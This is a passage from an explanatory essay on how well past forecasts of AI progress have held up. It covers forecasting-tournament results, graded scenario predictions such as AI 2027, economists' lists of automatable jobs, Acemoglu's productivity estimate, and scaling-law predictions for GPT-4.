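| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
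| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. Better language models contributed to all four surprises, so the surprises were not independent.

Over all the scored questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The superforecasters' scepticism about new technology made them less accurate on AI but helped them in some other fields, where the experts expected too much. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year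 directly from the air, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

The Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other that the current trend continues. Individual forecasters did worse than either rule. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast, but it still didn't beat trend extrapolation. That result covers every subject in the tournament, from weapons to energy, so it doesn't mean that a trend line would have predicted the jump on MATH, where scores had hardly moved before Minerva.

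### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had far more data to extrapolate from. The website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the 421 sets of answers. Most respondents said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

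| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
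| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some of the starting figures have two values because OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering. The overall FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right only because it averaged errors in opposite directions. The median forecast was around 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and around 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The Epoch AI analyst who wrote up the results had expected a score clearly above 50%, and thinks he read too much into o3's sudden improvement.

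The forecasters underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. Many of those who explained their answers cited the difficulty of the tasks instead of extrapolating from earlier scores. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores because such scores would suggest their models could help with cyberattacks.

On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, forecasters predicted a higher score than models achieved. They noted that companies were working hard to improve their scores and that benchmark scores often rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Both points were true, but the best score was only 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions explained the gap, because estimates put their share at 5–10%. An OpenAI audit in February 2026 makes them a likelier cause. OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which models often failed, and found that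 at least 59% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up around 16% of the whole benchmark, so part of the gap may come from faulty tests.

The largest miss was on revenue. The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But revenue grew almost fivefold from the true end-of-year figure of about $6.4 billion, so even someone who knew that figure and expected it to triple would have forecast too little, at $19.2 billion.

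Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score for these medians is about 0.26, slightly worse than for saying 50% each time, although three questions are very few. The weapons forecast added the most to the score. Many respondents argued that a model was unlikely to invent a new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they appear to have been wrong in not expecting a model to give meaningful help to someone with only basic training, which was the other way to meet the standard for a higher rating.

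People who believed human-level AI was close were not clearly better or worse at forecasting the next year. Those who expected it by 2030 scored slightly lower on the benchmark questions than other respondents, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Calibration applies to ranges too: about nine in ten of a forecaster's 90% ranges should contain the true answer.

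In November 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini invited readers of his website to make 30 forecasts for 2027 and 2030, most of them as ranges. His questionnaire, *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), drew people with very confident and very different opinions. One forecast was the percentage of human entrants that the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest.

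Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, identified overconfidence in people's forecasts without waiting for the outcomes. On the programming question, people's ranges overlapped so little that no possible answer lay inside more than half of them. At least half of the respondents will therefore be wrong, though all of them claimed to be 90% sure and could have answered "between 0% and 100%". Carlini saw the same overconfidence on all the questions, which is stronger evidence than a single question, where one surprise can make many careful people wrong.

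The AI Digest respondents did much better on this test. About a third of them chose to add 80% ranges to their forecasts. The share of ranges that contained the true value was lowest for revenue (58%) and highest for SWE-bench Verified (87%). Pooled across the seven questions in the table above, it was about 77%, close to the 80% they claimed. People who volunteer a range may be unusually careful. The respondents were also forecasting only one year ahead, mostly on scores with a recent history, whereas Carlini asked about events two to five years away. Overly narrow ranges are therefore common among AI forecasters, but not universal.

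### Forecasts that expected too much

Forecasters in the exercises above underestimated AI progress more often than they overestimated it. Predictions by people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years are a useful place to look for overestimates.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best known of these. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group, and Lifland co-wrote the scenario. In it, AI takes over programming at the leading AI company and then becomes far more capable than people, all during 2027. The scenario includes many dated numbers, so the authors could check its account of 2025.

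They published the results as *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). For each measure they compared the real rate of progress with the rate in the scenario, and overall they found that reality was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain.
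- OpenAI's valuation was supposed to rise from $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025, and did so by October.
- OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- The leading company was supposed to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The authors put the real lead at two months or less.

The figure of 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. The authors first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, which gave results from 58% to 66%. Counting each prediction equally would have raised the figure to a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. They reasonably preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI can do.

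An error in one of their graphs causes a similar ambiguity. Progress in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model that matched the scenario, but only 66% of the pace on the incorrectly drawn curve they had shown to readers.

The forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research did especially badly, mainly because the AI Futures Project now believes its starting estimate was too high. The group says its new estimate for late 2025 is about the same as its old one for the start of that year, so there seems to have been almost no progress when measured from the old starting point.

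The scenario also did not quite describe what its authors thought most likely. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland says the scenario's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median date when they began writing. By the time of the grading, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of programming was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

Since then the authors have moved their dates earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) puts Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers at mid-2028, compared with late 2029 three months before. The group's next update moved the dates slightly earlier still. A comment on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the authors, adds that revenue is now further ahead of the scenario and that valuation has roughly caught up. The 65% figure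 dates from early 2026, so the same exercise today might well give a higher number.

Kokotajlo has both underestimated and overestimated the pace of change. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario of the next five years. It predicted that AI would beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025 and that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not come. Scott Alexander lists these misses in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, but calls the scenario remarkably accurate overall. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so he is not a neutral judge.

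Company leaders have made bolder claims with shorter deadlines. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's own merged code in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic is one of the heaviest users of AI, and its figure comes from eight months after Amodei's deadline, so programmers in general had surely not reached 90% in time. But a forecast of little change would have been further from the truth.

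*AI Predictions Six Months Later* (Intelligibberish, 2026), an anonymous web page, complains that Amodei's claim was later narrowed to Anthropic alone. It also accuses Elon Musk of promising artificial general intelligence "within the next year" for several years running. Its examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how often such forecasters are wrong.

The deadlines for two of the boldest forecasts have not yet passed. A table in *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists Musk as expecting artificial general intelligence by the end of 2026. Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gave this a probability of around 6%, using its own, more precise definition of the term.

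A short deadline can also turn a correct idea into a miss. The annual *State of AI Report* grades its own predictions after a year, and in 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It marked this as a failure in 2024, but the prediction later came true. The report accepts the penalty on the grounds that a forecast must be able to be wrong about timing.

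### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about AI time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it can complete at a given success rate. The longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey ran. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 hours from superforecasters and 3 hours from the public.

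On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research organization METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That exceeded the public's forecast for December and was within half an hour of the other two forecasts. Nobody can score the forecasts until the year is over, but they allowed for very little progress in the remaining seven months.

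Other forecasters had the same trouble in 2026. The blog Planned Obsolescence published predictions for the year in mid-January, and by early March its prediction for time horizons at 50% success already seemed clearly too low. It had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes how the blogger later decided that this prediction had failed too, then found on a closer look that the case was less clear.

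Superforecasters were more sceptical than experts in the 2022 tournament, but the panel's longer forecasts show a change. The median superforecaster predicted that AI would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success in 2028, while the median expert predicted 2030. Between mid-2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters also raised their estimate of AI's importance in 2040 by about twice as much as experts did. They seem to have learned from their misses, but it is too early to tell whether they have adjusted by the right amount.

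### Why good general forecasters can do badly here

One reason is that forecasts of little change are usually right. Many questions in forecasting tournaments are about unlikely events that don't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute gives this as a reason why its two simple rules beat individual forecasters. Someone with a good record on such questions has good reason to predict only a small change from the present value.

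Benchmark scores can behave differently. Many problems in a set like MATH depend on the same few skills, such as reliable arithmetic and elementary algebra. A model that acquires these skills can suddenly go from failing almost every problem to solving a large share. It is therefore hard to tell from a score of 7% how far away 50% is.

Old information makes this worse. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, around July, the superforecasters were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%, although Minerva had just reached 50.3%. Steinhardt notes that some of them may have run out of time, and that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva's result. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the later stages. Some AI Digest respondents were still reasoning from a score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified after o3 had reached 72%.

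Even a forecaster who reads everything published learns of new results later than the companies do. One participant in both Hypermind's contest and the 2022 tournament declined to forecast MMLU because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. The public forecast was therefore less accurate than what he knew. Other readers of Steinhardt's second post argued over whether the participant should have used his knowledge. Doing so might have made a market more accurate, but it would have broken a confidence.

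Habit and ignorance would matter less if forecasters gave wide enough ranges. A forecaster in 2021 could have kept 12.7% as a central estimate for MATH and still allowed a real chance of a score of 50%. Steinhardt thinks his forecasts for 2024 held up better than those of the tournament's experts largely because he had practised calibration. His median was almost the same as theirs, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%, compared with their 95%.

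### Are AI questions simply harder?

The superforecasters may have done poorly only because AI questions are hard for everyone. Comparing a platform's Brier score on AI questions with its score on all its questions can't settle this, because the score also depends on how often the events happen. Suppose that 5% of the events in one set of questions happen and 50% of those in another. A forecaster who knows only these rates and gives them as every answer scores about 0.05 on the first set and 0.25 on the second. The second score is five times worse with no difference in skill. If Metaculus does worse on AI than on elections or epidemics, the reason could be that its AI questions are more evenly split between events that happen and events that don't.

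Comparing forecasters on the same question is more informative, because differences in difficulty can't explain the gaps between them. Metaculus and Hypermind both forecast the MMLU score for June 2023, and Metaculus came close while Hypermind missed badly, even with an extra month. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave each of the four AI results at least twice as much probability as the superforecasters did. Knowledge of the field probably explains much of these gaps.

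It doesn't explain everything. The experts still gave the Olympiad gold medal under a 10% chance less than three years before it happened. Metaculus's good forecasts here cover only two benchmarks over a single year. Its crowd has also been badly wrong in the other direction, when it gave a 90% chance that an Alphabet company would win the 2022 protein contest.

In the first years, forecasts for language and mathematics were mostly too low. If they had missed only because forecasting is difficult, one would expect them to be too high about as often. The results of the 2025 survey were more mixed. Scores were well above the forecast on one benchmark, moderately above on another, almost exactly as forecast on two, and below on one. By then forecasters had several years of rising scores to work from, and had seen earlier predictions of slow progress turn out wrong.

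## Why have lists of automatable jobs and tasks aged badly?

The forecasters in the previous sections picked a task and tried to predict when AI would be able to do it. Economists have usually sorted all the tasks in the labour market by whether a machine could do them, and left the date vague. Erdil thinks these lists are all flawed because they rest on the assumption that future machines would be better versions of the leading technique of the day.

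### Can anyone write down the rules?

Many later lists build on a scheme from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), devised to explain why computers seemed to benefit educated workers more than others. In this scheme, a task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. It is nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to program them, often because people can do the task but can't explain how.

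They also separate manual work from work with information, which gives four groups. They expect computers to replace people in routine work of both kinds, such as sorting parts or keeping records, and to make people more productive at nonroutine mental work, such as medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and managing. They expect computers to have little effect on nonroutine manual work, such as cleaning and truck driving.

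The economics fits in one equation:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is routine labour, L_N is nonroutine labour, C is computer capital, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Routine labour and computers are added together, so a firm can swap one for the other. Nonroutine labour multiplies the total, so an hour of it becomes more valuable as computers get cheaper and firms buy more of them.

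The distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks fits past changes in work well. Autor and colleagues scored American jobs by how much of each kind of task they involved, and set the 1960 average for each kind at the 50th percentile. By 1998 the average for routine mental tasks had fallen to the 44th percentile of the 1960 distribution, and the average for nonroutine tasks that involve dealing with people had risen to the 62nd. These shifts were largest in the industries that adopted computers fastest.

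The three economists left open whether the line between routine and nonroutine tasks would move. They wrote that nonroutine mental tasks do not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers, and they mentioned neural networks in a footnote as a technology under development. But the line was easy to mistake for a permanent one. In a 2004 book, Levy and Murnane wrote that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a driver follows when turning left against oncoming traffic. Six years later, Google announced that it had self-driving cars.

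Levy and Murnane may have been right that nobody could write the rules. Developers instead had the cars' software learn much of what it needed from data. Levy and Murnane's mistake was to conclude that a machine couldn't do the task because a programmer couldn't describe it, which is close to the mistake Dreyfus had made about chess.

### Seventy labels, 702 occupations

The best-known list tried to correct this mistake. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, kept the equation but changed what went into it. In place of routine and nonroutine labour, they put labour that computers could replace and labour that they couldn't. With enough data, they argued, it was already largely possible to automate almost any task, routine or not, unless it ran into one of three bottlenecks:

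- perception and manipulation, such as handling irregular objects in a cluttered home;
- creative intelligence, such as coming up with a good joke or a scientific theory;
- social intelligence, such as negotiating, persuading and caring for people.

To turn this into numbers, they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought the best equipment of the day could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about.

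They then took nine measures of each occupation from O*NET, a database built for the US Department of Labor. Each measure stands for one of the bottlenecks: finger dexterity for manipulation, for example, or originality for creativity. A statistical program called a Gaussian process classifier learned how the nine measures related to the 70 labels. It gives every occupation a score, f, with similar scores for occupations that have similar measures, and converts the score into a probability:

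P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 means about 88%. When Frey and Osborne ran the classifier on all 702 occupations in their data, those with a probability above 70% accounted for 47% of American employment. Newspapers have repeated that figure since, often as the share of jobs that would disappear.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labels and using it to predict the other half. It scored 0.89 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. This is good evidence that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but no evidence that they were correct. If the people who assigned the labels had misjudged what would be hard for machines, the classifier would have learned their mistake and applied it to the other 632 occupations.

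Some tasks appear in both schemes, so it is possible to compare the two with what happened:

| Task | Autor and colleagues, 2003 | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal writing | Computers help the worker | Automated soon | Language models draft legal documents; lawyers still answer for them |
| Truck driving | Little effect | Automated soon | People still drive nearly all trucks |
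| Medical diagnosis | Computers help the worker | Computers already doing some of it | Programs match specialists at some image reading; doctors still make most diagnoses |
| Persuading | Computers help the worker | Not automated soon | Chatbots out-argue people in some experiments; most selling jobs remain |

AI has turned out to be surprisingly persuasive. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some basic facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debater in 64% of the pairs where the two weren't equally persuasive. An online debate is a small part of a salesperson's job, so this doesn't show that machines can do the job. But Frey and Osborne had expected social intelligence to hold machines back even when the interaction was "reduced to pure text", and machines have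 advanced most in text.

### Labels, predictions and one second of thought

Between 2012 and 2019 the dominant AI technique was supervised learning, in which a program learns from many examples of an input paired with the right output. Ng (2016), in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, described nearly all recent AI progress this way. His table for executives paired a photograph with whether it contains a face, a loan application with whether the borrower will repay, and an English sentence with its French translation.

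Ng added a rule of thumb that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably do it now or soon. This has held up better than its reputation suggests, because Ng did not say that AI could do only such tasks. He also allowed that there "may well be a breakthrough" leading to higher levels of intelligence. But the rule doesn't help predict whether AI can do tasks that take longer than a second, and by 2026 the interesting question was how many hours of skilled work a model could do.

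Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell published a longer checklist in *Science* in 2017, with eight criteria for whether a task suits machine learning. They looked for well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of digital examples, clear feedback, and some tolerance for error (summarized in Wladawsky-Berger, 2018). They considered a task less suitable if it needed long chains of reasoning or common sense, a detailed explanation of the answer, or physical dexterity, or if the pattern to be learned changed quickly.

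The criterion about reasoning has aged worst, given the results AI companies reported on Putnam problems in 2025. The criterion about dexterity and Frey and Osborne's bottleneck for manipulation have both aged well, since robots still fold laundry more slowly than a shop employee.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb explained AI in terms of prediction, first in "The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence", an article in Harvard Business Review's *The Next Analytics Age* (2016), and then in a book, *Prediction Machines*. They described machine learning as "an advance, albeit a significant one, in statistics" that would make prediction cheap. When something becomes cheap, people use more of it and find new uses for it.

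A manager who read the book in 2018 would have looked for forecasts that AI could make cheaper, such as those of demand, fraud and machine failures, and would have had no particular reason to expect a program that drafts contracts. A language model does work by predicting the next word, but defending the theory on those grounds means stretching the word "prediction" to cover writing an essay or a computer program.

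After ChatGPT, the lists changed again. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) asked people and GPT-4 to rate the tasks in O*NET for exposure to large language models. A task counted as exposed if a model, alone or with added software, would at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. They estimated that about 19% of American workers could see at least half of their tasks affected.

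This list reverses one of Frey and Osborne's main conclusions. In 2013 they found that the jobs at risk were mostly badly paid and needed little education, whereas in 2023 exposure tended to be higher in better-paid jobs. Both teams used the same government database, so most of the reversal comes from their different ideas of what a machine could do.

### Did each list project the technique of its day?

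That reversal is good evidence for Erdil's charge, but he treats Frey and Osborne unfairly. He quotes them as writing that what computers can do ultimately depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for "each possible contingency", and says that deep learning proved them wrong.

The passage appears in the 2013 paper with slightly different wording but the same meaning. It introduces a section that mainly argues that machine learning was removing this limit. On the next two pages, Frey and Osborne write that computers are no longer confined to tasks that a programmer can reduce to rules, and are spreading to "every non-routine task where big data becomes available". The programmer doesn't have to foresee the contingencies that the machine must handle, because the data contains them. They also mention that algorithms may eventually learn from large databases of code to write programs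 to a person's specification, which is roughly what OpenAI's Codex did eight years later.

The criticism does apply to the bottlenecks they identified. They thought the main obstacle to machine creativity was stating human creative values clearly enough to program them, and that someone would have to supply chatbots with the common sense that people find hard to put into words. These are the old worries about writing down rules, which they had just dismissed for driving and translation. Language and image models later learned much of these values and this common sense from examples.

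Their labels had a similar limit. They were judgments about whether "state of the art" equipment could do each of the 70 jobs, so they applied only to the machines of 2013. The classifier could extend those judgments to other jobs, but it couldn't account for later machines.

The 2023 ratings have the same limit. Erdil notes that Eloundou and her colleagues found tasks needing scientific skills to be less exposed than others, but he expects scientific reasoning to be relatively easy for AI because of how humans acquired the ability. The mathematical results of 2025 and 2026 support his view so far, although mathematics is only one part of science and has unusually clear answers.

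He chose his examples to make a point, and he may not have noticed people whose lists aged well. The lists were also less wrong about physical work, where assuming that machines would keep their current weaknesses was roughly right for a decade. Projecting from the current technique fails only when a new one arrives, and it fails on the tasks that the new technique does well.

### Were they forecasts at all?

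The economists can reasonably reply that they were describing a technology and made no dated predictions. Autor and his co-authors were explaining the labour market of 1960 to 1998. Eloundou and her colleagues say outright that they make no predictions about how fast language models will develop or spread. A list of what a 2023 language model can help with is not wrong just because a 2026 model can do more.

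This reply only partly defends Frey and Osborne. They write that they did not try to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated, and that they left out wages, regulation and public resistance. But they also suggest that the high-risk jobs could be automated in "perhaps a decade or two", and that readers can treat the probabilities as a rough timeline. They expected automation to affect transport, offices and factories first, then slow down until engineers overcame the bottlenecks in creative and social work. That order is a forecast, and language models have since upset it by reaching writing and illustration while most warehouse and delivery work still needed people.

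The reply doesn't apply to anyone who turns an undated list into a dated forecast. Economists need to estimate how much of the economy AI will affect, and exposure scores are the obvious thing to use. The best-known forecast of this kind is by Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics.

### How to get from 20% to 0.7%

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem: if AI's effects come through cost savings on particular tasks, the gain for the whole economy is those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving on them.

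Erdil reconstructs the estimate from four rounded inputs:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to language models, weighted by wages | 20% |
| Share of exposed tasks that it would pay to automate | 23% |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 30% |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 50% |

Multiplying the first two figures gives the share of the economy affected, 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6%. Multiplying the last two gives the saving, 0.30 × 0.50 = 15%. Together they give 0.046 × 0.15 = 0.69% over ten years. Erdil gets 0.8% because he first converts the 15% fall in costs into a 17.6% rise in output for the same money (1/0.85 = 1.176).

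This is close to the actual figures. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about the April 2024 draft, quotes a gain of no more than 0.71%, and later versions of the paper give 0.66%. With 4.6% of the economy affected, those gains imply savings of about 15.4% and 14.3%, so Erdil's rounding accounts for the small differences.

However, Erdil mistakenly presents Acemoglu's figure as the expected rise in economic output, when it is the expected rise in productivity. Output should grow by more, since firms invest when they become more productive. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's estimate for GDP as 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, which is still small but about twice the figure Erdil criticizes.

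The 20% comes from the 2023 ratings, whose raters could imagine better software around a language model but not a much better model. Using it for a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI in 2034 will be able to help with about the same tasks as in 2023. Erdil calls the result a reasonable estimate for "LLMs, but better", and thinks that is the wrong technology to forecast.

Even if AI could help with every task in the economy, the gain would be only 0.23 × 0.15, or about 3.5% over ten years, if the other three inputs stayed the same. Anyone who expects AI to transform the economy has to reject those inputs too, and there are reasons to. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to pay to build a system for one particular task. A single trained language model can do many tasks, which spreads the cost. The 30% reflects people working faster with early AI tools,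 not machines doing the work alone. If half of all tasks were exposed, 80% of those were worth automating and the saving was 30% of total cost, the gain would be 12%. Those three numbers are invented, but they are as consistent with the theorem as Acemoglu's.

Acemoglu does consider tasks that are harder for AI, but he uses them to lower his estimate. He argues that early evidence comes from easy tasks, and that some of the later gains will have to come from tasks where the right decision depends on context and nobody can measure success objectively. AI learns less from such tasks, so it should save less on them. He effectively counts the hard tasks within the 4.6% and expects smaller gains from them, whereas Erdil would add them to the 4.6%.

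*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects more broadly that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. This seems right about the title and the headlines. The number is more useful as an answer to the narrower question of how much the economy would gain from using roughly the AI of 2023 wherever it is profitable.

Even that answer depends on how one reads the ratings. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to exposure data from the same research team. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, and puts the exposed share at about 40% of GDP, twice Acemoglu's figure. It estimates the gain by 2035 at 1.5%. Acemoglu's forecast runs to 2034, so it is too early to say which is closer.

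### Exposure, use and jobs

The 2023 exposure ratings can already be compared with what people use AI for. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson et al., 2025), a Microsoft study, sorted 200,000 conversations with the Copilot chatbot by the kind of work they involved and scored how well AI could support each occupation. Those scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the 2023 ratings. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that 97% of the tasks it observed people doing with Claude had been rated at least partly feasible in 2023.

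So the ratings described chatbots well. This was a fairly easy test, because people mostly bring chatbots the tasks that chatbots do well, and each company saw only how people used its own products. The conversations are also weak evidence about the tasks rated as out of reach. If a 2026 model could do one of those tasks but nobody had thought to ask, the task wouldn't appear in the conversations.

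In the Anthropic study, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but Claude's observed use covered only 33%. Some of the gap is probably due to people using other companies' models, and some to habit, legal restrictions or the work of checking the answers.

Employment is only an indirect test of these lists, because an occupation can also grow slowly for other reasons, such as imports or a shift in what people buy. Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in the OECD paper *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, looked at 21 countries between 2012 and 2019, using risk scores derived from Frey and Osborne's. Every country gained jobs overall. Employment grew by 6% in the riskiest occupations and 18% in the least risky. The ranking was therefore roughly right, but the riskiest jobs had not, on the whole, disappeared. Handel (2022), in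 *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, checked American occupations often described as threatened and found no general acceleration of job losses compared with earlier decades.

Machines can be able to do a job's main tasks without eliminating the job, as happened with cashiers. Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that self-service machines had already largely replaced cashiers' work. The machines could scan groceries and take payment, but American shops still employed around three million cashiers more than a decade later. Customers need help, machines break down, and some shops have removed self-service tills because of theft.

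Evidence on whether the newer exposure scores predict effects on jobs is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to follow workers in occupations with different scores. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed, and later versions of the study found a larger gap. Older workers in the same occupations did not see the same decline. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. Many used chatbots, often with their employers' encouragement, but the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the study ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

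The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because firms can stop hiring beginners without cutting the pay or hours of existing employees. Young workers in exposed jobs, many of them programmers, were also looking for work after a boom in technology hiring had ended and interest rates had risen. The American team tried to allow for such shocks by comparing workers within the same firm. This removes some of the problem, but a firm may still have cut back on junior programmers for reasons unrelated to AI. The exposure ratings identified a group whose prospects worsened after 2022, but whether AI was the cause is still disputed. The ratings can't settle the dispute because they measure only what a language model could help with.

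## Can measured trends predict when a particular ability appears?

The task lists in the previous section were based on the machines of a single year. Companies that train language models have to look further ahead, because they must decide how much to spend on a model before it exists. They make these forecasts with scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's average prediction error to its size and to the computing power and data used to train it.

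A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that did come next, so better guesses mean a lower loss. One common form of scaling law is

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss and C is the computing power used for training. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows, and c is the error that more computing power cannot remove.

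OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a well-known test of this formula. OpenAI fitted it to small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used the formula to predict the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code, and the prediction was very accurate. A later law, in *Skaling* (2026), predicts the loss of training runs that use a lot of computing power from runs that use little, with an average error of about 0.6%. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports errors below 1% for models of particle-physics data trained with up to 113 times as much computing power as any model used in the fit.

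But a loss doesn't correspond to any particular ability. If it falls from 2.0 to 1.8, the model typically gives the right next word a probability of about 17% instead of 14%. Nobody can tell from the loss alone whether the model has learned to add four-digit numbers. To forecast an ability, a developer also needs to know how loss or computing power relates to success on the task, and that relationship is much less regular.

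### What OpenAI could predict about GPT-4

OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's programming ability on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of −ln(pass rate) fell smoothly as computing power grew, and extrapolated this trend from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended.

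The report shows the result for one group of problems, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI writes that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. This was impressive for 2023, though OpenAI evaluated its own forecasts.

OpenAI's method works only if every small model solves every problem at least once, given enough attempts, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. OpenAI therefore predicted how much more reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that small models already solved occasionally, but did not predict when a model would first solve a problem that no smaller model had solved.

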